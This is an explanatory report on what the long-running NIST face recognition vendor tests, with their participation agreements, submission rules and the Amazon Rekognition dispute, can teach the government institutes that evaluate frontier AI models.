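# Lessons from long-running government vendor tests for institutes that evaluate frontier AI

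## Government vendor tests and the institutes that now test frontier AI

A vendor test is one that a government runs, or pays someone to run, on products or prototypes that companies supply. Governments hold these tests because they can't judge the technology they buy and regulate from marketing material or from companies' own figures, which come from data and conditions the companies chose. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, does much of this work. NIST has tested speech recognizers, search engines and fingerprint matchers, but its best-known test is of face recognition. Some vendor tests happen once, while others are standing programs that the tester repeats or keeps open so that companies can submit each new version of their software.

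Since late 2023, several governments have also set up institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The face recognition program is their closest forerunner. In that program too, a public laboratory measures software that private developers revise every few months, and it must test the same task repeatedly while keeping the answers secret.

### Benchmarks and gates

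A benchmark reports measurements, whereas certification determines whether a product meets a fixed requirement. A product that fails may be shut out of a market.

NIST's face recognition test is a benchmark. One part of it uses photos taken by officers' webcams at border crossings. Every system has a threshold, the similarity score above which it declares two faces to be the same person. NIST compares systems at the threshold where each wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. In the October 2026 results, the best system at that setting failed to match 0.28% of the pairs that showed the same person, and the median developer's system failed on 4.70%. These figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the test. They don't include a pass mark. A border agency might find a 4.70% failure rate intolerable, while an office that checks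 badges at the door might accept it. According to NIST's overview of its face evaluations, their purpose is to inform agencies that must work out where and how to deploy the technology.

US emissions rules work the other way. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it may sell a new model, and a car far below the pollution limit gets the same certificate as one just under it. Certification therefore gives less information than a benchmark, but it determines whether the car can be sold. A buyer can also use a benchmark as a pass-fail test by writing a minimum score into a contract, so the labels "benchmark" and "certification" describe what the tester does with a result, not what others do with it.

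Seven other programs show how the two kinds of result are spread across fields.

| Program | Who runs it | What it tests | Benchmark or gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition evaluations | NIST | Software that transcribes recorded speech | Benchmark |
| Machine translation evaluations | NIST | Translation software, scored against human translations | Benchmark |
| Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) | NIST, with Defense Department support | Search systems, on shared collections of documents | Benchmark |
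| Minutiae Interoperability Exchange (MINEX) | NIST | Whether one company's software can match fingerprint data that another's encoded | Both: error rates, plus a pass mark for federal identity cards |
| Cryptographic Module Validation Program | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, through accredited private laboratories | Encryption hardware and software, against a federal standard | Gate |
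| Vehicle emissions certification | Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution from new vehicle models, against legal limits | Gate |
| New Car Assessment Program (crash ratings) | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Protection of occupants in a crash, on a scale of one to five stars | Benchmark |

MINEX is a mixed case because it tests whether products work together as well as how accurate they are. A guard at one agency has to be able to check a card that another agency issued, perhaps with a different company's software. NIST has run successive editions of the test since 2004, and its overview of twenty years of fingerprint evaluations lists MINEX beside tests that measure accuracy alone.

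The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both rates cars and sets minimum safety standards for them, and it keeps the two jobs separate. The star ratings don't pass or fail a car, but every new car must meet the standards, whatever its rating. People who ask why AI has no crash test tend to be thinking of the standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing and finds it very different, because the companies take part voluntarily and there is no national standard at the end of the process.

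### Technology, scenario and operational evaluations

How closely a test resembles real use is separate from what its result is used to decide. Biometrics specialists distinguish three kinds of test by how closely they resemble real use, and the terms are useful well outside biometrics.

In a technology evaluation, the tester runs software on stored data, such as a program that compares photographs from a file. Every system gets the same input, and the tester can repeat the test on the same photographs the next year. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including cameras and people, in a mock setting such as a laboratory corridor built to resemble an airport gate. It can reveal problems that stored data hides, such as a camera that cuts off the heads of tall people, but it can't be repeated exactly because volunteers never walk through a corridor in quite the same way twice. An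 operational evaluation tests the system at the real site with its real users. It comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but at a working border nobody knows for certain who the impostors were, so the tester often cannot tell how many the system missed. Its results may also be a poor guide to how the system would perform at another airport.

NIST's face tests are technology evaluations, with one early exception. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the 2000 round ran all systems on a standard database and separately tested how usable the products were for controlling access to a place. Later rounds did not test whole systems, but other organizations do. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, runs a Biometric Technology Rally, which Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* describes as measuring accuracy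 in a simulated field test. A low error rate from NIST is therefore evidence about how an algorithm performs on a certain kind of photograph, and a purchaser still has to find out how the system performs in the lighting and other conditions of its own building.

### The face recognition program

The history starts with FERET (Face Recognition Technology), a Defense Department program of the 1990s that paid researchers to develop face recognition for security, intelligence and police work. FERET evaluated prototypes in 1994, 1995 and 1996. By 2000 companies were selling finished systems, and the first Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) measured those. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, and further rounds followed in 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. The largest identification experiment grew from 498 people in 1994 to 37,437 in 2002,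 according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002*. The number of comparisons rose from about 14.5 million in 1996 to about 15 billion in the larger of the two 2002 tests.

The 2013 edition ran from July 2012 to the end of 2013, and a company that finished a better algorithm just after the deadline had to wait for the next round. In February 2017 NIST opened a test with no end date for 1:1 verification, which checks one face against one claimed identity. NIST said this would let developers submit software when it was ready. In 2018 it added a test of 1:N identification, which searches for one face in a database of N people, using databases of at least 10 million people. NIST (2019) promised to update the 1:N report continuously from autumn 2019 as new algorithms arrived.

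The last change was mostly a renaming. In 2023 NIST split FRVT into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers who is in a picture, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other properties of a picture, such as how old the person looks or whether somebody has blended two faces into one passport photo. The rules for taking part did not change, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

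The program is now very large. NIST's 1:1 table lists one algorithm per developer, and Neurotechnology counted 451 on October 19, 2026. In March 2023, the same company put the number of vendors tested since 2017 at 267. The 1:N track is smaller. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* gives earlier running totals of 369 algorithms for 1:N and 814 for 1:1. The main 1:N collection that NIST (2020) described held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, all sequestered so that developers never see them. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) describes the benchmarks as free, open to developers anywhere, and black-box, meaning that NIST examines an algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it works inside.

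Keeping a test open lets NIST run new experiments without organizing a new test, because it already holds hundreds of working algorithms and millions of photographs. In 2019 it measured how the error rates of nearly 200 algorithms differed between demographic groups. When the pandemic came, it digitally added masks to photographs it already had. By the end of November 2020 it had results for 152 algorithms, 65 of which developers had submitted since mid-March.

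But an open test still depends on one laboratory's machines. In August 2025 NIST paused its face and iris tests (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). NIST was publishing results again by early 2026.

Face recognition has become greatly more accurate over the course of NIST's testing program. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) cites a miss rate of 0.13% for the best systems in NIST's test when searching 12.4 million people. Better algorithms and far more training data produced most of that gain, and the program contributed a record of it that no vendor controlled.

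### The evaluation institutes

The British institute came first. The UK government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the science ministry and describes its work as research into what advanced AI can do and how to reduce its risks. Much of that work is testing companies' models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

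The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release. Companies cooperate voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, and they conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

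The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. It has tested several for hacking ability and found that recent ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is a fair estimate of how far its early view of hacking risk would lag behind the frontier if the companies stopped cooperating. It could still test closed models as a customer after their release, but by then the public would have them too.

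The American institute has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches a September 2026 executive order telling federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order that agencies still follow unevenly (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

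CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. ABC News puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that budget is about $80 million. In 2026 CAISSI stopped publishing its test reports, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It tests models under voluntary agreements. No federal law requires developers to submit their models, and CAISSI cannot approve or block a release.

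In that respect it resembles NIST's older biometric testing program. The PATRIOT Act required NIST to measure biometric products but gave it no power to demand them, and companies submitted their algorithms anyway. A voluntary test can clearly last for decades, but it is much less clear whether it can do so with only a handful of very large companies, where the absence of any one would leave a gap.

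The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up as part of itself in 2024, is a different sort of body because it enforces a law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets the Commission, acting through the Office, demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and require access to them, including their source code. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

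The Office may evaluate a model only when the provider's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could do harm across the whole EU. The Act does not require developers to obtain approval before release, so even the Office, the strongest of these bodies, issues nothing like an emissions certificate. The Office can instead inspect models already on the market.

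An international network formed in 2024 links the institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to a UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network and the British and American institutes all dropped the word "safety" from their names within a single year.

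The network has no authority over developers. Its main product so far is a guidance document, finished in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the document's topics, including choosing benchmarks that fit a test's aim, keeping results comparable between testers, and drawing out a model's best performance. The guidance document builds on guidance that the American center drafted, and NIST (2026) said openly that the center would keep promoting US interests in the network's discussions.

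Comparing results across institutes requires an international agreement because several laboratories test the same models, each with its own settings and scoring method. NIST never had this problem with face recognition because one laboratory ran every algorithm on the same photographs. The network's members have also encountered the old question of how much of a system to test. Singapore's institute has written about evaluating a complete AI system in a realistic environment rather than the bare model. This is the same step as moving from a technology evaluation to a scenario evaluation.

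## Who takes part, and on what terms

Any company, university or research group that develops face recognition software may enter NIST's test after signing a contract. The contract for 1:N identification, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), is four pages long, and one signed copy covers every algorithm the organization submits afterwards. NIST uses nearly the same terms in other tests, such as its fingerprint test (*Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation*, 2025). Most of the clauses stop participants from getting the benefits of a public test without taking its risks, and the rest protect participants from NIST.

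### The participation agreement

NIST refuses anonymous entries. Someone with the authority to commit the organization must sign, along with someone who knows the software in detail, so a company can't later disown a bad score as one engineer's experiment. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists further checks. The company must write from its own email domain (NIST rejects gmail.com, mail.ru and qq.com addresses, among others), it must have a real presence on the web, and the provider's name on the software must fairly represent whoever sent it. These checks make it harder for a company to enter under an invented name and return under its own only if it liked the score, though a determined vendor can still get around them.

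By signing, the organization accepts that NIST will publish all its results online under its name. It can't limit publication to the photo collections on which it did well, or withhold the results of a version that did badly. Not every NIST test is this strict. For software that detects blended faces in passport photos, NIST promised only to share named results with the participants, and said it might also present them at government meetings, at conferences or in journals. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes a test of face recognition in video that had a private first round. Developers got report cards in the summer and had until early September to send in improved software, with a public report to follow. A private round makes entering less daunting for a company new to the problem, but it also gives every developer feedback on the test before the public sees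 a score.

An organization can withdraw without its participation being disclosed only until NIST receives its software. If companies could leave after seeing their scores, the weak ones would go, and buyers would see only the stronger systems. If the worse half of 100 developers dropped out, for example, the published median would be roughly the score of the 25th best, and the table would not show that anyone had left. When software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops the test and asks for a corrected version. This leaves a gap, because NIST posts no results for slow software, though it reserves the right to post that the software was unable to finish.

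NIST treats the software that companies submit as confidential business information. Companies encrypt it before sending it, and NIST promises not to pass it to any third party without written permission. NIST may run it only for the agreed test or to correct errors in earlier runs. Without the promise, a police force could ask NIST for a free copy of the best algorithm, or a competitor could obtain a copy and reverse-engineer it. The fingerprint contract also lets NIST use the software in its other studies of forensic algorithms. The scores and other test data belong to the program, so a company can't suppress its error rates by claiming to own them.

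The confidentiality terms don't override the legal rights and duties of federal employees to talk to Congress, to report lawbreaking or waste to an inspector general, or to report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This exception is boilerplate in a test of face matchers, but it matters more in a test of whether an AI model can help somebody build a weapon, where it would determine what a worried government scientist may report and to whom.

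The company also promises not to file any claim over the test against the program's staff, sponsors or contractors or against any US agency, and not to ask for payment for its materials, travel or labor. Without the promise on claims, a vendor that ranked poorly could make publication very expensive by suing. NIST owes the company little beyond the test. It doesn't have to follow the company's recommendations or give it special consideration on future contracts, and the fingerprint contract extends this to every federal agency. Taking part therefore doesn't entitle a company to any preference, though an agency may still ask for good NIST scores in its own tender.

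Participants may use their published results as they like if they state that the results are not an endorsement by NIST and link to the test's website. The disclaimer matters because a hurried reader could mistake a company's announcement of its results for the US government's opinion of the company. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French maker of identity systems, announced that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in the 1:N test and that this reaffirmed its leadership.

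Under another clause, anything NIST posts about the test on the program's website overrides the contract. NIST can therefore change the test without renegotiating with several hundred developers. Without that power, a program that never closes would be very hard to run.

### Why companies sign, and who can't get in

In return, a company gets a free measurement that it couldn't make itself. No developer can assemble official portraits of 12 million people and also prove to customers that it never trained on them. The company still pays its own engineers to fit the software to NIST's interface and make it run on Linux.

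Vendors also take part because it helps them sell. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts. In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, a representative of the vendor TECH5 says customers use the fingerprint tests as a reference when they choose large systems for passports, elections and civil identity. NIST tests only the matching algorithms in those systems. The pressure to enter grows with the number of entrants, because a buyer who can look up nearly every bidder will ask why one is missing. By 2022, 296 developers had entered the 1:1 track, according to Biometric Update.

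These motives are strong enough to bring in companies with little reason to trust the US government. SenseTime, a Chinese developer, kept submitting algorithms and ranking near the top after NIST's parent agency, the Commerce Department, put it on an export blacklist in October 2019. Clearview AI, an American company that sells police the ability to search billions of photographs it copied from the web, also submitted its software to NIST, in 2021. It had earlier advertised a perfect score on its own test, which it said followed a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but the ACLU rejected the comparison.

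Some products can't enter. NIST tests software on ordinary flat images and told developers in 2019 that it didn't expect to use 3D ones, so phone systems that measure the depth of a face, such as Apple's Face ID, can't take part. NIST also excludes software that has to contact a server while it runs.

The 1:N track also has an entry requirement. In its 2019 report on identification, NIST required developers to show high accuracy in 1:1 verification before they could take part, which left much to NIST's judgment. In October 2026 NIST set an explicit minimum accuracy in the 1:1 test for new participants, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). The most likely reason for the requirement is that searching a database of 12 million people takes far more computing than comparing pairs of photographs, and there is little point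 in running that search with software that can't manage the easier task. A fixed threshold is also fairer to newcomers, who can look up their 1:1 results and know whether they qualify.

An entry requirement changes what the results mean, though. By 2022 only 105 developers had entered the 1:N track, about a third as many as in 1:1. Some of the rest presumably had no interest in searching databases, but others weren't good enough to qualify. The median 1:N result therefore describes only developers that NIST had already screened, and a buyer shouldn't expect it from a vendor chosen at random.

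### Amazon's Rekognition

Amazon started selling Rekognition, a cloud-based image analysis service, in 2016, and police departments soon became customers. Privacy SOS, a website of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch and therefore not a neutral source, noted that Rekognition was missing from all three parts of NIST's FRVT, which covered verification, identification and demographic differences. It quoted Amazon as explaining that Rekognition cannot be downloaded and tested outside Amazon's cloud, and that testing components in isolation would not replicate how customers use the service.

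Amazon's reason about downloading is weak on its own. Privacy SOS pointed out that 99 other vendors had packaged their algorithms for NIST, including Microsoft, which sold face recognition through its own cloud. But Amazon had identified a real conflict with NIST's rules. Grother and colleagues warn that if NIST catches software trying to reach a server, it stops all the organization's tests and deletes its reports. The rule keeps vendors from collecting the test photographs, which NIST could hardly keep secret if it sent them to Amazon's computers.

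Amazon's other reason is better. A packaged algorithm doesn't include the settings that customers get with the service, and the dispute that followed was largely about one of those settings.

In July 2018 the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition the way any customer could. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, it paid $12.33, kept the default match settings, and compared pictures of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. Rekognition matched 28 members, just over 5%, to somebody else's arrest photo. Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud business, replied with a similar experiment that used more than 30 times as many faces and raised the confidence threshold from the default 80% to 99%. Rekognition misidentified no members, as Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial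 recognition technology* reports.

Both results can be right. The ACLU's 5% is a share of the people it searched for, and each search compared one face with 25,000 others, for about 13.4 million comparisons in all. If each of the 28 wrongly matched members had one false match, the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly declares a match, was about two in a million. That is only about twice the FMR at which NIST compares border-crossing systems. Amazon's rerun involved at least 400 million comparisons without a false match, so its threshold was much stricter.

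But a stricter threshold also makes a system miss more people who are in the database. Neither experiment could measure those misses, because neither searched for people who were in the database. NIST reports both false matches and misses at the same threshold on the same photographs, which is the evidence the argument lacked. Wood cited NIST's research in Rekognition's defense, but described the technology NIST had studied as far behind Amazon's. Because Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to NIST, nobody outside the company could check that claim.

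The dispute continued into 2019 as members of Congress kept writing to Amazon. Representative Jimmy Gomez called its answers to two earlier letters a "paste job", according to Biometric Update's *Members of U.S. Congress criticize Amazon responses in new letter*. The AI researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini then published an audit in which Rekognition's August 2018 version made far more errors classifying the gender of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that classifying gender is a different function from matching faces, and that the version was out of date. The first objection is valid in that an error rate for one function doesn't measure the other, but the poor results on darker-skinned women were a good reason to ask for a matching test too. A group of researchers cited the audit when they called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law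 enforcement. Amazon suspended police use in 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop.

For about two years, NIST had no figures for Amazon's Rekognition, the most disputed face recognition product in the United States. NIST described the participants in its 2019 work as a substantial majority of the industry, which was fair as a count of companies. But a count gives a cloud service that thousands of customers can switch on the same weight as a university prototype. NIST's demographic study that year found that the gaps between groups varied greatly from one algorithm to another, and nobody could say where Rekognition fell in that range. The usual worry about voluntary tests is that weak companies stay away, so the published results make the market look better than it is. That may not have happened here. Amazon may have been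 avoiding a bad score, or it may have been telling the truth about its architecture, and the outside tests don't show which.

In April 2021 four industry trade groups asked Congress to pay for upgrades that would let NIST test cloud services, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tech and Business Groups Urge Investment in IT Modernization* (2021). Amazon was a member of one of them, the Internet Association. The groups' letter, the Security Industry Association's *SIA Coalition Letter Urging IT Modernization FRVT Investment* (2021), argued that government agencies often use face recognition through the cloud and that NIST should test it that way. Cloud testing would have dealt with Amazon's objection, but money alone doesn't solve the problem of sending secret photographs to the vendor.

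Customers noticed the gap too. In *AWS Rekognition NIST*, a thread on Amazon's support forum, someone asks whether Amazon plans to have Rekognition tested, because many of their company's contracts require it. The only answer points to FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services. Someone objects in a follow-up that FedRAMP concerns security, not how well the system matches faces.

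### Aliases, and cars from the dealer

A tester that wants reluctant companies to take part can hide their names. The Department of Homeland Security does this in its Biometric Technology Rally, where it publishes the results under aliases. An analysis of the 2018 rally covered eleven commercial systems and 363 volunteers. Darker skin was associated with slower and less accurate results, though the effect was smaller in the more accurate systems. The aliases let the department's researchers publish this without a dispute with the companies, and the finding was useful to anyone studying the field, but an airport choosing a system couldn't tell which ones to avoid.

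Aliases also allow the selective reporting that NIST's ban on late withdrawal is meant to prevent. A company can reveal its alias if it did well and keep quiet if it did badly.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not need carmakers' agreement to crash-test and rate their cars. It buys new cars from dealers, as any customer would, so a carmaker can neither decline the test nor prepare a special car for it. A carmaker can pay for a test of a model the agency did not choose, but it cannot veto the agency's choices. Because the agency must wait until a car is on sale, the first customers may have no rating to go by. Whether a government can test AI models this way depends mostly on whether the developer has released the weights.

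### The terms for frontier models

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so a government that wants to test them before release has to ask the developers for access. The US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, joint research on testing, and feedback to the companies in collaboration with the British institute. That autumn and winter, the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, giving the models' names and scores. The arrangement resembled the one face recognition vendors had in government tests.

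Later agreements have moved toward national security. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and the agreements can cover models with reduced safeguards. A developer's consent gives testers much more here than it does in face recognition. An ordinary customer who asks a closed model for help with a nerve agent will mostly learn how well it refuses. Testers generally need a version that only the developer can supply to find out what the model could do if somebody got past the refusals.

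The British institute's access to models began with pledges that leading developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. That access is just as voluntary, as the 17-day interruption of September 2026 showed. The institute has also used aliases, calling the five publicly available models in its May 2024 report Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers learned roughly what the models could do in chemistry and hacking, but not which developer had the weakest safeguards.

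A government can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, as the highway agency does with cars. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers. The report named every model, and its findings about DeepSeek's security were harsh.

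Testing without consent loses a safeguard against botched installations. Before NIST scores a face algorithm, it checks that the software gives the same output on NIST's machines as on the developer's. DeepSeek's models had no such check. A car from the dealer arrives assembled, but the operator of an open-weight model has to choose the settings and the software around it, and a poor choice can lower the score. There is also a political problem if a government names foreign models in public reports while it tests domestic ones in confidence, because readers can't tell whether the foreign models are worse or just more visible.

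In the autumn of 2026 two developers gave outside assessors access on terms that no government has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

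Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position, since bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot dismiss them. Still, a company that gives up its veto over a report has accepted the main point of NIST's publication clause, even though the evaluators see far more than NIST sees of a face algorithm.

| NIST's term for face recognition | Government tests of closed frontier models | Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
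|---|---|---|
| Any developer may enter on one standard form | No: separate agreements with a few developers | No: the developer agrees terms with each assessor |
| NIST publishes all results under the company's name | No: CAISI stopped publishing its reports in 2026 | Partly: assessors publish, and the developer may redact |
| No withdrawal without trace once NIST has the software | None made public | None made public |
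| The tester keeps the software confidential | Yes | Yes, through redaction and agreed scopes |
| No claims against the tester | None made public | None made public |
| No special consideration on contracts | None made public | Not applicable |
| The tester can change the test by posting new rules | None made public | None made public |

Of the terms used in vendor tests, only confidentiality, which protects the vendor, has a full counterpart everywhere. The public knows about governments' agreements with AI developers mainly from press releases, so some of the missing terms may exist in private. But a private promise not to withdraw quietly is of little use to outsiders. If a developer stopped an evaluation halfway because it was going badly, there would be no public record unless the institute chose to make one.

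The other serious gap is the lack of a clause on contracts. A face recognition vendor may hope to sell to a federal agency, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all already sell to agencies on a large scale, or have tried to. NIST's sentence would be easy to copy. Without it, a developer might reasonably wonder whether declining a test would hurt its chances of a contract, and its competitors might wonder whether agreeing had helped.

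NIST has already carried some of the old terms over to AI. In July 2026 it announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary test of AI models on data that their developers never see. The first tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Any model that fits the interface and follows the rules can enter, according to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, and the government protects submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive material that is not secret. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST promises to report results for every submitted system and identify the submitter.

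The old terms are easy to keep in AITE because a poor score in genomics causes little embarrassment and a good one doesn't help attackers. A report on how well an unreleased model hacks could embarrass its developer and help attackers. Those risks are a fair reason to redact parts of the report or delay it, but not to omit that the test took place, who ran it, or whether the developer stopped it early.

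## What is submitted, when, and how the test is run

A company that has signed NIST's agreement submits its software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Most of the detailed rules for the software exist so that everyone can tell afterwards which version NIST measured and under what conditions. Governments that test frontier models find both harder to establish.

### From library to report

Developers submit their software as a compiled library, a file of machine instructions that another program can call, rather than as source code. NIST publishes the interface, a list of functions that every library must provide. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) describes three main functions for the 1:1 test. The first loads the developer's settings. The second turns a photograph into a template, a block of data that describes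 the face in a format the developer chooses. The third compares two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST's test program calls these functions, keeps the templates and records the scores.

The library's file name contains the developer's name and a three-digit number, which starts at 000 and rises by one each time the developer sends another library. NIST publishes results under that label, so "acme-007" would be the eighth library from a company called Acme. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) also forbids license checks and caps on the number of runs, and it requires the library to keep working for at least six months. NIST won't switch a library between modes, which leaves it almost no settings to get wrong. A developer with two methods must let the software choose between them or send two libraries.

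The developer encrypts the file and signs it with a digital key, and NIST rejects anything whose signature doesn't match the key listed on the paper agreement. Encryption keeps competitors from reading the file in transit, and the signature stops anyone else from submitting software in the company's name. For its 2024 video test, NIST asked for a download link from an ordinary file-sharing service such as Google Drive, but not Dropbox.

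NIST then takes the library through validation, timing, the full evaluation, the report and publication, finishing each step before starting the next. For validation, the developer has already run the library on a small set of images supplied by NIST and sent in the results. NIST runs the library on the same images and compares the two sets of results. Usually the templates and scores agree exactly. If they don't, Grother and colleagues explain, NIST emails the differences, and the developer can send a corrected library or ask NIST to continue anyway. The validation images needn't resemble the real test photographs, because this step only checks that the software behaves the same on NIST's machines as on the developer's. If a library passes validation and then scores badly, NIST's installation is unlikely to be the cause.

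NIST uses the timing step to check that a library is fast enough to test. On one processor core, the median time to make a template from a 640 by 480 pixel photograph must be under 1.5 seconds, and the median time to compare two templates must be under 0.1 milliseconds. Until March 2021 the limit for a comparison was 5 milliseconds. A billion comparisons would keep one core busy for 58 days at the old limit and 28 hours at the new one. NIST needs very large numbers of comparisons for every developer to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

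A time limit also affects the scores, because faster software can be less accurate. NIST (2020) gives the example of two algorithms from the Japanese company NEC, one of which prepared templates much faster than the other but missed twenty times as many people. A developer with a very accurate but very slow method has to speed it up or stay out of the test, so NIST's table shows the best software that runs within NIST's limits. That is useful to most buyers, since a border gate, for example, can't take a minute per traveler.

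In the full evaluation, the library must return a template for every photograph, even one where it finds no face. Otherwise, a developer could write software that rejected difficult photographs so that only easy ones counted toward its error rate. Scripts then produce the report. NIST regenerates it whenever another algorithm finishes, so the report on a university's algorithm can change a year later because a company's results were added.

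### Why the software may not learn or phone home

NIST forbids a library to adapt to any of the photographs it receives. Grother and colleagues defend this as realistic because suppliers almost always ship face recognition software with a fixed model that doesn't change until the customer installs an upgrade. Training also takes expert researchers days or weeks of collecting suitable pictures and making trial runs, and NIST does not want to do that work for suppliers.

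Learning during the test would also cause a practical problem. NIST splits each test across many machines, so copies of a library that learned as they ran would diverge, and a score would depend on which photographs each copy had seen first. Grother and Ngan therefore require the same output for the same input, whatever the software did before, and NIST checks for libraries that break the rule. Grother and Ngan's 2017 plan limited a training step on 6,000 images to 12 hours, but by November 2019 NIST was telling developers that software may not adapt to anything it is shown.

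The ban on outside contact is stricter still. A library may use only the computer's main memory, unless the interface provides for something else. If NIST detects an attempt to reach anything else, it may stop the organization's tests, delete its reports and make the violation public. The ban protects the secret photographs. It also protects the measurement, because a library that could reach the vendor's computers could get its answers from a much larger system there, or from a person, and NIST would no longer be measuring the file it holds.

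### Rounds and the open test

NIST ran its face tests in rounds before 2017 and returned to rounds for identification in 2018. *Face Recognition Vendor Test FRVT 2018* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) set deadlines in February, June and October. A developer could send three algorithms to the first phase and two to each of the others. NIST shared the first phase's results only with the developers and its government partners. Rounds let NIST test everyone on the same photographs at the same time, and it scheduled the second phase to finish near the end of the government's financial year, when agencies needed the figures.

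Fixed rounds disadvantaged developers whose schedules didn't fit, so NIST made the verification test always open in 2017. But it couldn't run a round and an open test at full speed on the same machines, so it planned to close the open test to submissions from mid-February to the end of May 2018 and again from July to mid-September, about half the year in all. The identification test later became open too, accepting submissions from June 2019.

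NIST takes submissions first come, first served, whatever the size of the company. In the open test's early years the wait was short. In early July 2019, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported results for algorithms that 18 developers, half of them new to the test, had submitted in early June. It was the sixteenth edition of the report in 25 months. NIST limits how often a company may submit, both to protect the machines and to slow down developers who might tune their software to the test data. The minimum interval was three months at first and is now four.

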